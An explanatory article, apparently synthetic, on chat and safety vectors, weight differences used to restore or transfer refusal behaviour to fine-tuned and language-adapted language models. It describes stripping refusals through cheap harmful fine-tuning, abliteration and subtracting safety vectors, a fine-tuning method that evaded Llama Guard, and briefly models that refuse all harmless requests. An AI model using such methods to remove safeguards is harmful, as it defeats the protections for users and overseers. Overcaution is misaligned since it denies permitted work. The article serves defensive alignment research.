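# Chat vectors and safety vectors: restoring and transferring alignment by adding weight differences

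## What chat vectors and safety vectors are

A chat vector is the weights of a language model released for conversation minus the weights of the earlier version from which its developers made it. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the model computes. Anyone who has both versions can calculate this difference number by number and add it to the weights of a third, related model. The third model then tends to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, although nobody trained it to do either. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) named the technique and applied it to models trained further in a new language.

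A safety vector is a narrower weight difference, meant to capture refusal behaviour without the rest of the chat behaviour. Researchers compute it by taking a copy of the released model that has lost its refusals and subtracting its weights from those of the original. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, added such a vector to models whose refusals had weakened during later training. Adding either vector takes one pass over the weights, which requires very little compute compared with a training run. Researchers need to measure how much refusal behaviour returns and what the model loses in exchange.

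### From a base model to an aligned model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no particular disposition to answer a question or to decline one. Developers then train it to do both. In supervised fine-tuning, they use instructions paired with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model. The result is an aligned model, which companies often label "chat" or "instruct"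 when they release it.

All of this training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and knowledge, so an aligned model has no separate refusal component that a later user could leave untouched when changing the weights.

Users later change the weights further. Continual pretraining resumes next-token prediction on new text, such as text in another language, and usually starts from the base model. Fine-tuning trains a model on a smaller set of examples of its intended task, such as solved mathematics problems. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. The fine-tuning update is the total change in the weights from the aligned model.

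Many users prefer LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) to save memory and storage. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W. A LoRA update is therefore also a weight difference, though a much more constrained one.

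Training on foreign-language text or solved mathematics problems does not reward the model for refusing anything. It changes the weights to fit the new examples, and if the model's refusals depended on the weights' old values, they weaken unintentionally.

### Task arithmetic

The arithmetic behind both kinds of vector comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a task vector as a model's weights after training on some task minus its weights before. If τ is the vector and θ the weights of the model that receives it, then

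new weights = θ + λτ

where λ is the coefficient, a number that sets how much of the vector to add. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying values on held-out data. With a coefficient of 1, adding the vector to the model it came from reproduces the trained model exactly. The interesting cases are those in which the receiving model is a different one.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The base model has (1.0, 2.0) and the aligned model has (1.2, 1.7), so the chat vector is (0.2, −0.3). Someone else continues pretraining the base model on Chinese text and gets (1.1, 2.5). Adding the chat vector gives (1.3, 2.2), or (1.2, 2.35) with a coefficient of 0.5. The second weight can cause trouble because the Chinese text raised it by 0.5, alignment training lowered it by 0.3, and the combined value was tested in neither training run.

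Ilharco and colleagues tried three operations, the first of which was adding several task vectors to one model. An image classifier with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and one with all eight of their vectors added kept 91.2%.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic text the model generated fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the drop in toxicity was not something any change to the weights would have caused. By the same logic, subtracting a chat vector or a safety vector weakens alignment.

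The remaining operation was analogy, of the form "A is to B as C is to D". In the toy example above, the base model is to the aligned model as the Chinese base model is to the Chinese chat model that nobody has trained. Ilharco and colleagues tested analogies on classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A small model trained on Amazon reviews scored 88.6% on Yelp reviews. The analogy raised this to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% that training on labelled Yelp reviews achieved.

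The two models must share an architecture, because the addition matches their weights one to one. In all of these experiments, the models had also started from the same pretrained weights. The vectors combined less well when the fine-tuning had used a high learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights.

### Why adding weights can work

Neural networks are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two weight changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Adding the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace this failure to the order of the hidden units, the intermediate values inside each layer. Shuffling these units, together with the weights attached to them, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from separate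 random starts therefore have their units in unrelated orders, and adding their weights combines numbers that don't correspond. Models with a common ancestor inherit its order, so a given weight does roughly the same job in each.

A common ancestor also keeps the models close together. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, and models fine-tuned from the same start tend to lie in one basin, a region where the error stays low along the straight line between them. Song and Zheng show that the error of the average of two such models exceeds the mean of their two errors by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between them. This bound does not cover adding a full chat vector. In the toy example, the four models are the corners of a parallelogram, and the average of the aligned model and the Chinese model is its centre. Adding the full chat vector to the Chinese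 model gives the corner opposite the base model, which is twice as far from the base model as the centre is.

Low error along a line would not be enough if the two changes interfered with each other. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, meaning that different directions in the weights govern the model's behaviour on different kinds of input. A perfectly disentangled chat vector would change how a model treats instructions without affecting its Chinese. Ilharco and colleagues had already noticed that vectors for different tasks lie nearly at right angles, and suspected that this limits interference. In the image model CLIP, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), weight disentanglement holds best in a small region around the pretrained weights, which is another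 reason to expect large changes to cause problems.

Another argument for adding weight differences comes from how models are trained. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) points out that after one epoch of plain gradient descent, a task vector is exactly the negative gradient of the task's error times a constant. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Because the gradients of two errors add up to the gradient of their sum, adding two such vectors is the same as taking one training step on both tasks at once. The equality is only approximate for longer training, which includes alignment training.

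Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with separate, clearly defined tasks. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) acknowledges that it is still unclear which features of pretraining produce disentanglement. Refusal also does not fit the theory neatly, because harmful requests can appear in any language and on almost any subject, so there is no clearly defined set of inputs that a refusal vector should leave unaffected. The theory makes it plausible that an alignment vector will work on a related model, but how well it works has to be measured.

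### Measuring refusals

Researchers test refusals by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and grading the answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and used GPT-4 to grade each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). Their harmfulness score is the average grade, and their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether each answer was harmful. Their unsafety score is the percentage of answers to harmful questions that GPT-4 labeled harmful, excluding answers it declined to label.

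Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer, but papers count compliant answers in two ways. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts every answer that contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". Checking for phrases takes little compute but can mislead. In one *Safety Offset Learning* experiment, the attack success rate was 94% while the mean harmfulness score was 2.47, so many of the answers counted as compliant fell well short of full assistance.

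A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on every one of these measures. Measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, exposes this problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed refusal sentence, its attack success rate dropped to zero, but it also refused all 200 harmless instructions in a held-out set, compared with 3% for the aligned model they started from. A claim to have restored a model's refusals needs both rates, along with scores on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, to show whether the model can still do other tasks.

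### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Later work builds on evidence from Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models that are now long out of date. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples also raised the rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0% in five training steps, and a hundred examples raised it to 80.0%.

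Training on harmless data also did damage, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but they did not determine which.

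In October 2026, Wang and colleagues gave a more exact account, in which the danger lies in the change of behaviour that an example trains, whatever its content. If an aligned model would at first refuse a prompt and the training example answers it, the model learns to replace refusing with answering, even if the prompt was innocent. To test this, they inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, kept the harmless answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs. With four keywords scattered through each instruction, the model refused 91% of the prompts before training, and its attack success rate on harmful requests was 69% afterwards. With the same four keywords in a block at the end, it refused 94% before training, but the attack success rate was only 5% afterwards. They think the gap arises because the model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place and keep its refusals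 everywhere else. They ran each condition only once, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

They then rewrote whole instructions, with no fixed pattern, so that the model would tend to refuse them. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of these examples raised the mean harmfulness score from 1.01 to 2.82, although Llama Guard, a content filter, flagged none of them. Unaltered Alpaca examples raised the score only to 1.13.

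That last figure seems inconsistent with the damage Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca. The fine-tuning method probably explains much of the difference, since Wang and colleagues used LoRA and the Llama results of 2023 came from full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues compared the two directly. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. The full fine-tuning used a learning rate that Qi and colleagues had described as aggressive, and it also weakened the model's general abilities, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%.

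An aligned model refuses very few ordinary Alpaca instructions, so learning to answer requests it once refused cannot explain this collapse. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) instead proposes that updates for an unrelated task start out at right angles to the directions on which alignment depends, and that the curvature of the error surface then bends the path of training into them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects other possible explanations, including findings that alignment acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a sparse set of weights.

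The most useful result for repairing a model is that its ability to refuse may survive fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal state after each layer as though it were the output. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and went higher. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut one fine-tuned model's attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing its weights. After the 100-example runs, training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate to zero. A repair may therefore only have to strengthen refusal relative to compliance, rather than teach it from scratch. Looking for that adjustment in the difference between two existing sets of weights takes little compute.

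## Choosing which two models to subtract

Users nearly always start from the aligned model and choose what to subtract from it. They can subtract the released base model, a copy of the aligned model that they fine-tune until it stops refusing, or a public copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals. None of these models refuses reliably, but each also differs from the aligned model in other ways, and adding the vector transfers those differences too.

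### Subtracting the released base model

Huang and colleagues made their chat vectors by subtracting the base model from the chat model. The base model is freely available wherever the developer has published it. The difference contains everything the model learned after pretraining, including the chat format, refusals, and sometimes the ability to follow a conversation over several turns. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Chinese model on single exchanges only, then added the chat vector, and in their example the model recalled a phrase from earlier in the conversation. Meta's own chat model did not recall the phrase after the same further training.

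A user whose model cannot yet hold a conversation wants all of this. A user whose model still converses well but has stopped refusing wants only one part of it. That model already contains the chat vector once, because it descends from the aligned model:

fine-tuned model = base model + chat vector + fine-tuning update

Adding the chat vector again with coefficient λ gives

base model + (1 + λ) × chat vector + fine-tuning update

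so the model's format and style move beyond those of the aligned model, along with its refusals. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the base model for a related reason. RLHF and DPO train helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference between the aligned model and the base model carries both. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) supports this concern with its finding that the main directions of this difference make useful and harmful fine-tuning alike more effective.

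There may also be several aligned models to choose from, because different teams may have trained chat models from the same base. Huang and colleagues took vectors from three chat models built on Llama 2 and added each to the same Traditional Chinese model. GPT-4 rated how well the resulting models followed instructions, giving 7.03 out of 10 with Meta's vector, 6.85 with one from Tulu 2 and 7.28 with one from Xwin. A vector cannot supply refusals that its aligned model lacks, so a user should also test that model on harmful requests before subtracting.

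### Subtracting a copy that has lost its refusals

To isolate refusals, a user would ideally subtract a model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. Developers rarely release such a model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) adds that even the "helpful-only" models that companies keep for internal use may have had some safety training. Researchers therefore make an unaligned counterpart from the aligned model.

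Bhardwaj and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The copy still follows instructions and uses the same chat format, so most of what the two models share cancels in the subtraction. If u is the weight change from this fine-tuning, then

safety vector = aligned model − (aligned model + u) = −u

The safety vector is therefore a harmful fine-tuning update with its sign reversed. It isolates refusals only if the fine-tuning changed nothing else, but a model trained on a hundred answers may also learn their typical length, tone or range of subjects. Bhardwaj and colleagues relied on their own earlier work for the claim that such training leaves a model's general usefulness intact. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used 500 harmful pairs in *LSSF* and argue that the resulting vector also has a part that suppresses general ability.

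The user has to make this counterpart only once for each aligned model and fine-tuning method. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one counterpart with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, to match how the damaged models were trained. They used the two resulting vectors for all five fine-tuning tasks. They did not test whether a vector made from one aligned model works on another.

People have also published copies of many open models with the refusals removed. Some of them use abliteration, an edit that stops the model from using an internal direction associated with refusing. Yoon and colleagues prefer this edit because it involves no further training on example answers, and a new training set would introduce other differences. They wanted to compare the answers of aligned and unaligned models, but the same argument applies to subtracting their weights. They concede that the edit may slightly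 affect other abilities.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how cleanly such a difference captures refusals in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They subtracted an abliterated copy from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found the main direction of the difference in each layer. Removing only that direction from the aligned model raised the success rate of attacks on it from 20% to 64%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 80% to 79%, and its MMLU score from 74% to 73%. The difference therefore contained something the model needed for refusing but hardly needed for these other tasks.

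The difference did not contain everything that can make a model stop refusing. Ma and colleagues measured how much of other models' weight changes lay within its main directions. The share was 99% for a model that had lost its refusals through the same kind of edit, though this is partly true by construction. For a model that had lost them through fine-tuning and complied with 63% of harmful requests, the share was about 0.1%, no more than for models fine-tuned on mathematics or code. Merging this model into the aligned one raised the attack success rate from 20% to 47%, and removing the overlapping directions from the merge lowered it only to 45%.

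This is a serious limitation for anyone repairing a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning caused the damage. A vector made from an abliterated copy may point in a direction that fine-tuning did not change. It could still strengthen refusals in some other way, but Ma and colleagues removed directions from merged models instead of adding the vector to a weakened one, so their results don't show whether it would. A counterpart made by fine-tuning seems safer here, since it at least loses its refusals by a similar process.

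Public copies also vary in quality. One abliterated copy that Ma and colleagues tried had an attack success rate of 21%, almost the same as the aligned model's 20%. Subtracting it from the aligned model would give a vector that contains very little refusal behaviour. Testing both models on a set of harmful requests first would reveal this problem.

### Training a matched pair

A developer who controls the training can come closer to the ideal pair. Yoon and colleagues trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other on 20,000 safety examples, so neither model had to be made by reversing earlier training. This is the cleanest pair described here, but the safety examples were all in English while the ordinary instructions covered several languages, so subtracting one model from the other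 would also capture a shift towards English.

They used this pair to check their results from abliterated copies. A judge model compared the aligned and unaligned answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the score is how often it preferred the unaligned one. In English, the matched pair scored 57.9%, and the larger Qwen3-32B paired with its abliterated copy scored 57.4%. In Chinese, the scores were 41.5% and 55.6%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the gap to heavier Chinese alignment training in the released model. That is plausible, but the pairs also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show how closely an abliterated copy resembles a model that never had safety training.

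### Why the base model was enough for Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict the case against subtracting the base model. Hsu and colleagues calculated the difference for Llama-2-7B-Chat once by subtracting Meta's base model and once by subtracting a copy fine-tuned on a few harmful examples. They then used each difference to repair a LoRA update trained only on harmful examples. GPT-4 graded the repaired models' answers on Qi and colleagues' harmfulness scale, and the two sets of grades were "extremely close". Hsu and colleagues therefore made the released base model their default, so users don't have to train a model to subtract.

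However, they used the difference only as a filter on the LoRA update. They kept the part of the update that lay along the directions of the difference and discarded the rest. Extra content in the difference has a much smaller effect when the difference is used as a filter than when it is added to a model.

Suppose a model has three weights, the first controlling refusals, the second controlling answer format and the third unaffected by alignment training. Subtracting the base model from the aligned model might give (0.3, 0.4, 0), and subtracting a refusal-free copy might give (0.3, 0, 0). Adding the first vector to a model changes its format weight by 0.4, but adding the second does not change that weight. The vectors can also be used to filter a harmful update, such as (0, 0.1, 0.8). A simplified filter keeps only the changes to weights that the vector also changes, so the first vector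 leaves (0, 0.1, 0) and the second leaves nothing. Both filters remove the large change of 0.8, so the two repaired models would behave similarly. The first vector's format component lets the change of 0.1 through, but filtering does not add that component to the model.

The experiment was also poorly suited to revealing a difference. The safest grade is 1, and with the base model subtracted, the repaired model averaged 1.055, compared with 1.058 for the original aligned model and 4.66 for the unrepaired one. That left almost no room for either method to do better. The update had been trained only on harmful examples, so it contained no useful skills for a filter to preserve. A filter that deleted the entire update would have restored the aligned model exactly and scored just as well.

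The result therefore supports using the base model to build a filter, at least for Llama 2, but provides little evidence about which vector to add. A direct test would be to add each vector separately to the same weakened model and compare the two resulting models' refusals and other abilities. Neither Bhardwaj and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues report this test.

### Checking that the weights match

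Before subtracting, a user should check that the two models have weight matrices with the same names and shapes, and that the model receiving the vector matches them. Models with matching shapes may still not share an ancestor, because a developer can train two generations separately with the same architecture. The developer's documentation usually names the model each version started from. The size of the difference is a rough second check, because fine-tuning usually produces a difference much smaller than the weights themselves.

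Differences in vocabulary cause the most common mismatch. A language model's input (embedding) layer and output layer each store a set of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Developers who adapt a model to a new language often add tokens for that language, perhaps 10,000 of them, which makes both layers larger. The chat vector has no values for the new tokens, so its shapes no longer match those of the adapted model.

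Huang and colleagues met this problem with Breeze-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on Traditional Chinese. They added the vector with a coefficient of 0.5, leaving out the embedding and output layers. GPT-4 scored the result at 7.77 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 7.34 for the chat version trained by Breeze's developers. Chat behaviour therefore transferred without the two layers, but Huang and colleagues did not report a refusal score for this model.

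A user who omits the two layers can recover part of what is lost by copying those layers' weights for special tokens from the aligned model. Aligned models rely on these tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) copied these weights in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. Without this step, the GSM8K score of their adapted Llama 3.1 model fell from 58% to 37%, and its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 47% to 39%. They had trained the aligned model on the new language and then blended it with the original, so the benefit may differ when a user adds a chat vector to a base model. Their safety tests covered truthfulness and hateful text, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

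Two vocabularies can also have the same size but list their tokens in different orders. The addition would then run without an error but combine the weights for unrelated tokens, so a user should compare the token lists as well as the shapes.

Some model families have no public base model to subtract. Yamaguchi and colleagues list Phi-3, Phi-4, EXAONE-3.5, Velvet and Trillion as families released only as chat models, and Microsoft withheld the Phi base models for safety reasons. Users can still build safety vectors for these families, because both kinds of refusal-free copy are made from the aligned model.

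The table matches each starting point to a pair of models.

| What the user holds | What to subtract from the aligned model | What the vector will contain |
|---|---|---|
| A base model trained further on new text | The released base model | Instruction following, chat format and refusals together |
| A fine-tuned model with weakened refusals, and the means to train a counterpart | A copy of the aligned model fine-tuned on a small harmful set | Mostly refusals, plus the reverse of anything else that training changed |
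| The same weakened model, but no harmful data or training budget | A public refusal-free copy, once tests confirm that it complies | The refusal behaviour that one edit removed, which may not match the damage |
| A LoRA update to filter | The released base model | All the directions of alignment training, used only to decide what to keep |
| Control over the original training | A matched model trained without safety data | The effect of the safety data, including its language and style |

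## Giving chat behaviour and refusals to a model trained on a new language

Most open language models learn mainly from English text. A team that wants a model for another language usually takes one of them and continues pretraining it on text in that language. To add chat behaviour and refusals, the team would then need example instructions and answers in the new language, and for RLHF it would also need speakers of the language to compare answers. Few teams can afford this. Huang and colleagues instead reused the alignment training that Meta had already done in producing its chat model, by adding the chat vector:

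new chat model = base model + language update + chat vector

The language update is the weight change from continual pretraining. An alternative is to continue pretraining the aligned model instead of the base model. The result is still the base weights plus the chat vector and a language update, but this update can undo part of the chat vector. Pretraining the base model avoids this because it adds the full chat vector afterwards. However, the vector may work less well on the updated weights, because Meta trained its chat model from the original ones.

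### The experiment in Traditional Chinese

Huang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports and similar sources. They used GPT-4 to generate about 80,000 Chinese instructions with answers for fine-tuning. They compared four ways of making a chat model. First, they used the standard method of fine-tuning the Chinese base model on these instructions. Second, they added the chat vector to the base model without fine-tuning. Third, they added the chat vector to the fine-tuned model. Fourth, they continued pretraining Meta's chat model on the same Chinese text and fine-tuned it on the same instructions.

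To test instruction following, they translated the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark into Chinese. GPT-4 scored each answer by comparing it with its own answer, which counted as a perfect 10. To test safety, they took 200 prompts from each of seven categories of Safety Prompts, a Chinese benchmark, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in the four categories where the models differed most, and the average over all seven.

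| Chat model | Instruction score | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Privacy | All seven | Safety answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.13 | 66.0% | 24.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Chat vector only | 7.03 | 13.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Meta's chat model, trained further and fine-tuned | 6.46 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 99.9% |

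Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model cut unsafe answers from 299 to 47 out of 1,400. In the three categories omitted from the table (physical harm, mental health and ethics), the fine-tuned model already gave unsafe answers at most 4% of the time, so the vector had little to improve.

The comparison with Meta's chat model is fair because both models were trained on the same Chinese text and instructions. The retrained chat model gave 110 unsafe answers, more than twice as many as the fine-tuned model with the vector, and followed instructions less well. When asked where to get drugs, it listed pharmacies, black markets and the internet, whereas the fine-tuned model with the vector declined in Chinese. One would expect these results if continued training had weakened Meta's alignment. The instruction-following test had only 80 questions, so the gap between 7.03 and 7.37 may not mean much.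 But the ranking of the four models stayed the same when Huang and colleagues added a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the user's question, although every score fell.

The advantage over the retrained chat model disappeared under role-play attacks. On 1,000 such prompts, the fine-tuned model with the chat vector gave unsafe answers 32.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the retrained chat model. The vector still helped, since the rate with fine-tuning alone was 46.6%. The model with the vector but no fine-tuning had the lowest rate, 23.0%, but it tended to answer in English, which makes its safety scores hard to interpret.

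Huang and colleagues also gave the models the openings of toxic passages in Chinese and scored the continuations with Perspective API, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.16 for the Chinese base model, 0.09 after fine-tuning and 0.07 with the vector alone. This test measures how a model continues a text, so it provides little evidence about whether the model declines requests.

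### Answers in the wrong language

When asked in Chinese where to get drugs, the model with only the chat vector refused in English. This problem of replying in English was much worse in Chinese-LLaMA-13B, which another team had trained on Chinese text. Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to this model and to its fine-tuned version, Chinese-Alpaca-13B, with coefficients of 1 and 0.5.

| Model | Coefficient | Instruction score | Unsafe answers on insults | Unsafe answers, all seven categories | Safety answers in Chinese |
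|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA | 1 | 7.07 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.5 | 4.61 | 47.5% | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Chinese-Alpaca (fine-tuned) | 0 | 7.58 | 5.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Chinese-Alpaca (fine-tuned) | 0.5 | 7.89 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Chinese-Alpaca (fine-tuned) | 1 | 7.86 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 48.1% |

With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA looks like one of the safest models in the study, yet about four in five of its answers to the safety prompts were not in Chinese. The judge's instructions covered only whether an answer was safe and appropriate, not what language it was in, so an English refusal counted as a success.

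An English refusal to a harmful Chinese prompt still withholds help, but it is much weaker evidence than a Chinese refusal that the model can refuse in Chinese, because the model may have fallen back on what it learned in English. Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful Chinese prompts with 80 English refusals and 20 Chinese answers, 10 of which are harmful. Its unsafe rate would be 10% overall but 50% among its Chinese responses.

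The actual figures for Chinese-LLaMA rule out anything so extreme. It gave unsafe answers to 10 of the 1,400 prompts, and about 290 of its answers were in Chinese. Even if all 10 unsafe answers were in Chinese, only 3.4% of the Chinese answers would be unsafe. But the prompts it answered in Chinese may have been the easier ones. Huang and colleagues also did not test whether the model would still refuse if a user asked it to reply in Chinese.

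Scores for instruction following can hide the same problem. Chinese-LLaMA with the full vector answered only 65% of the Vicuna questions in Chinese, yet it averaged 7.07 from GPT-4, which had been instructed to consider the use of the target language. If the other answers had scored zero, the Chinese ones would have needed an average above the maximum of 10, so GPT-4 must have given substantial credit for answers that the intended user might not be able to read.

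Halving the vector brought the answers back into Chinese but raised the unsafe rate on insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. The instruction score also dropped to 4.61, so half the vector was not enough to make a base model into a competent chat model, and refusals are part of chat behaviour. Because the experiment changed the language of the answers and the strength of the alignment at the same time, it cannot show whether the unsafe rate rose because the refusals only worked in English or because the alignment was weaker.

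Fine-tuning first and then adding half the vector avoided both problems. Chinese-Alpaca could already follow instructions in Chinese, so the vector did not have to supply that ability. The model was also fairly safe before Huang and colleagues added the vector. It gave 24 unsafe answers out of 1,400, and half the vector reduced these to 6. This result therefore hardly tests whether half a vector can supply refusals to a model that lacks them. Better evidence comes from the Traditional Chinese model, where fine-tuning followed by the full vector cut unsafe answers on insults from 66.0% to 7.5%, and every answer to the safety prompts was in Chinese.

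The same full vector made Chinese-Alpaca answer in English about half the time, but the fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model kept answering in Chinese. Huang and colleagues did not work out why the two models differed. A team using the method therefore has to check which language its own model answers in, on harmful prompts as well as ordinary ones. When the full vector did cause English answers, they were more common on the safety prompts than on the Vicuna questions.

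### Knowledge, English and other languages

Adding the vector could also have damaged what the model had learned from Chinese text. Huang and colleagues tested this on a smaller 7B model trained on different data, using TMMLU+, a multiple-choice test in Traditional Chinese covering 66 subjects. The base model trained on Chinese scored 25.91%. It scored 26.93% with the vector added and 27.30% when fine-tuned instead. They concluded that the model had largely kept its knowledge. But each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model's score started so close to chance that it had little room to fall, so the result does not show that a stronger model would keep its knowledge.

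The effect on English was much clearer. On the English version of the Vicuna questions, Meta's 7B chat model scored 7.91, the Chinese model with the vector scored 7.04, and the fine-tuned Chinese model scored 1.64. In Chinese, the model with the vector scored 6.58 and the fine-tuned model scored 6.33. The chat vector comes from training mostly in English, which may explain why it preserves English so well and why it sometimes makes a model answer in English when the user wants Chinese.

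The order of the steps may matter too. When Huang and colleagues added the vector to the 7B model before fine-tuning it, the Chinese score was 6.49, slightly below the 6.58 from the vector alone. They did not test that model's safety, but later fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so adding the vector last is more cautious. *EstLLM* (2026) does this for Estonian, adding a scaled chat vector after the model's own instruction and preference training.

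With the chat vector added, a 7B Korean model scored 6.08 on the translated Vicuna questions, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned version, and all its answers were in Korean. Huang and colleagues did not test the safety of this model or of Breeze, the Traditional Chinese model built from Mistral. Their evidence that refusals transfer therefore comes only from Chinese models descended from Llama.

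Later results on other tasks have been uneven. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) added the difference between an instruct model and its base to models adapted to Galician, Swahili and Urdu. Scores rose in all three languages on XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On translated school mathematics problems, they rose for Swahili and Urdu but fell for Galician, and on MMLU they fell for Urdu and Galician. The paper suggests the way the model splits Urdu into tokens and known weaknesses of simple weight addition as possible causes, but does not identify a clear one.

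### Adapting the aligned model directly

Huang and colleagues found that continuing to train the chat model worked worse than adding the chat vector. Because some developers release no base model, Yamaguchi and colleagues also continued training the chat model, then tried to repair the damage this caused. Their method, ElChat, needs only ordinary text in the new language. They tested it on Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu.

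They first added 10,000 tokens to the aligned model's vocabulary and trained it on 500 million tokens of text. To limit the damage, they changed only the embedding and output layers and the two layers at each end of the network. They then blended the adapted model with the original aligned model. For a simple weighted average, the blend is

(1 − α) × aligned model + α × adapted model = aligned model + α × language update

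so blending amounts to keeping the whole chat vector and shrinking the language update. In the 7B and 8B models, α was 0.7 for the first and last layers and 0.5 for the layers next to them. (The main experiments used a curved path between the two models instead of a straight average, with similar results.) Finally, they copied the original model's special-token weights.

The chat vector and ElChat can be compared on English tests of following precise instructions and solving GSM8K problems. The scores here are averages over the seven languages the models were adapted to.

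| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 70% | 70% | 73% | 84% |
| Aligned model trained on new text, no repair | 40% | 51% | 34% | 33% |
| Adapted base model plus chat vector | 39% | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| ElChat | 54% | 70% | 47% | 58% |

Training the aligned model on new text without any repair did about as well as adding the chat vector, so ElChat's lead came from the repair. Much of that repair might help the chat vector too. With Llama, ElChat's lead over the chat vector shrank to a few points without the copied special tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not report results for a chat vector model with the same weights copied in, which would have been a fairer comparison.

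In the new languages, neither the chat vector nor ElChat was clearly better. On summaries, translation and multiple-choice questions, each scored higher in about half of the comparisons. On mathematics problems in Bengali, the chat vector scored 60% against ElChat's 46% with Qwen2.5, but 31% against ElChat's 51% with Llama.

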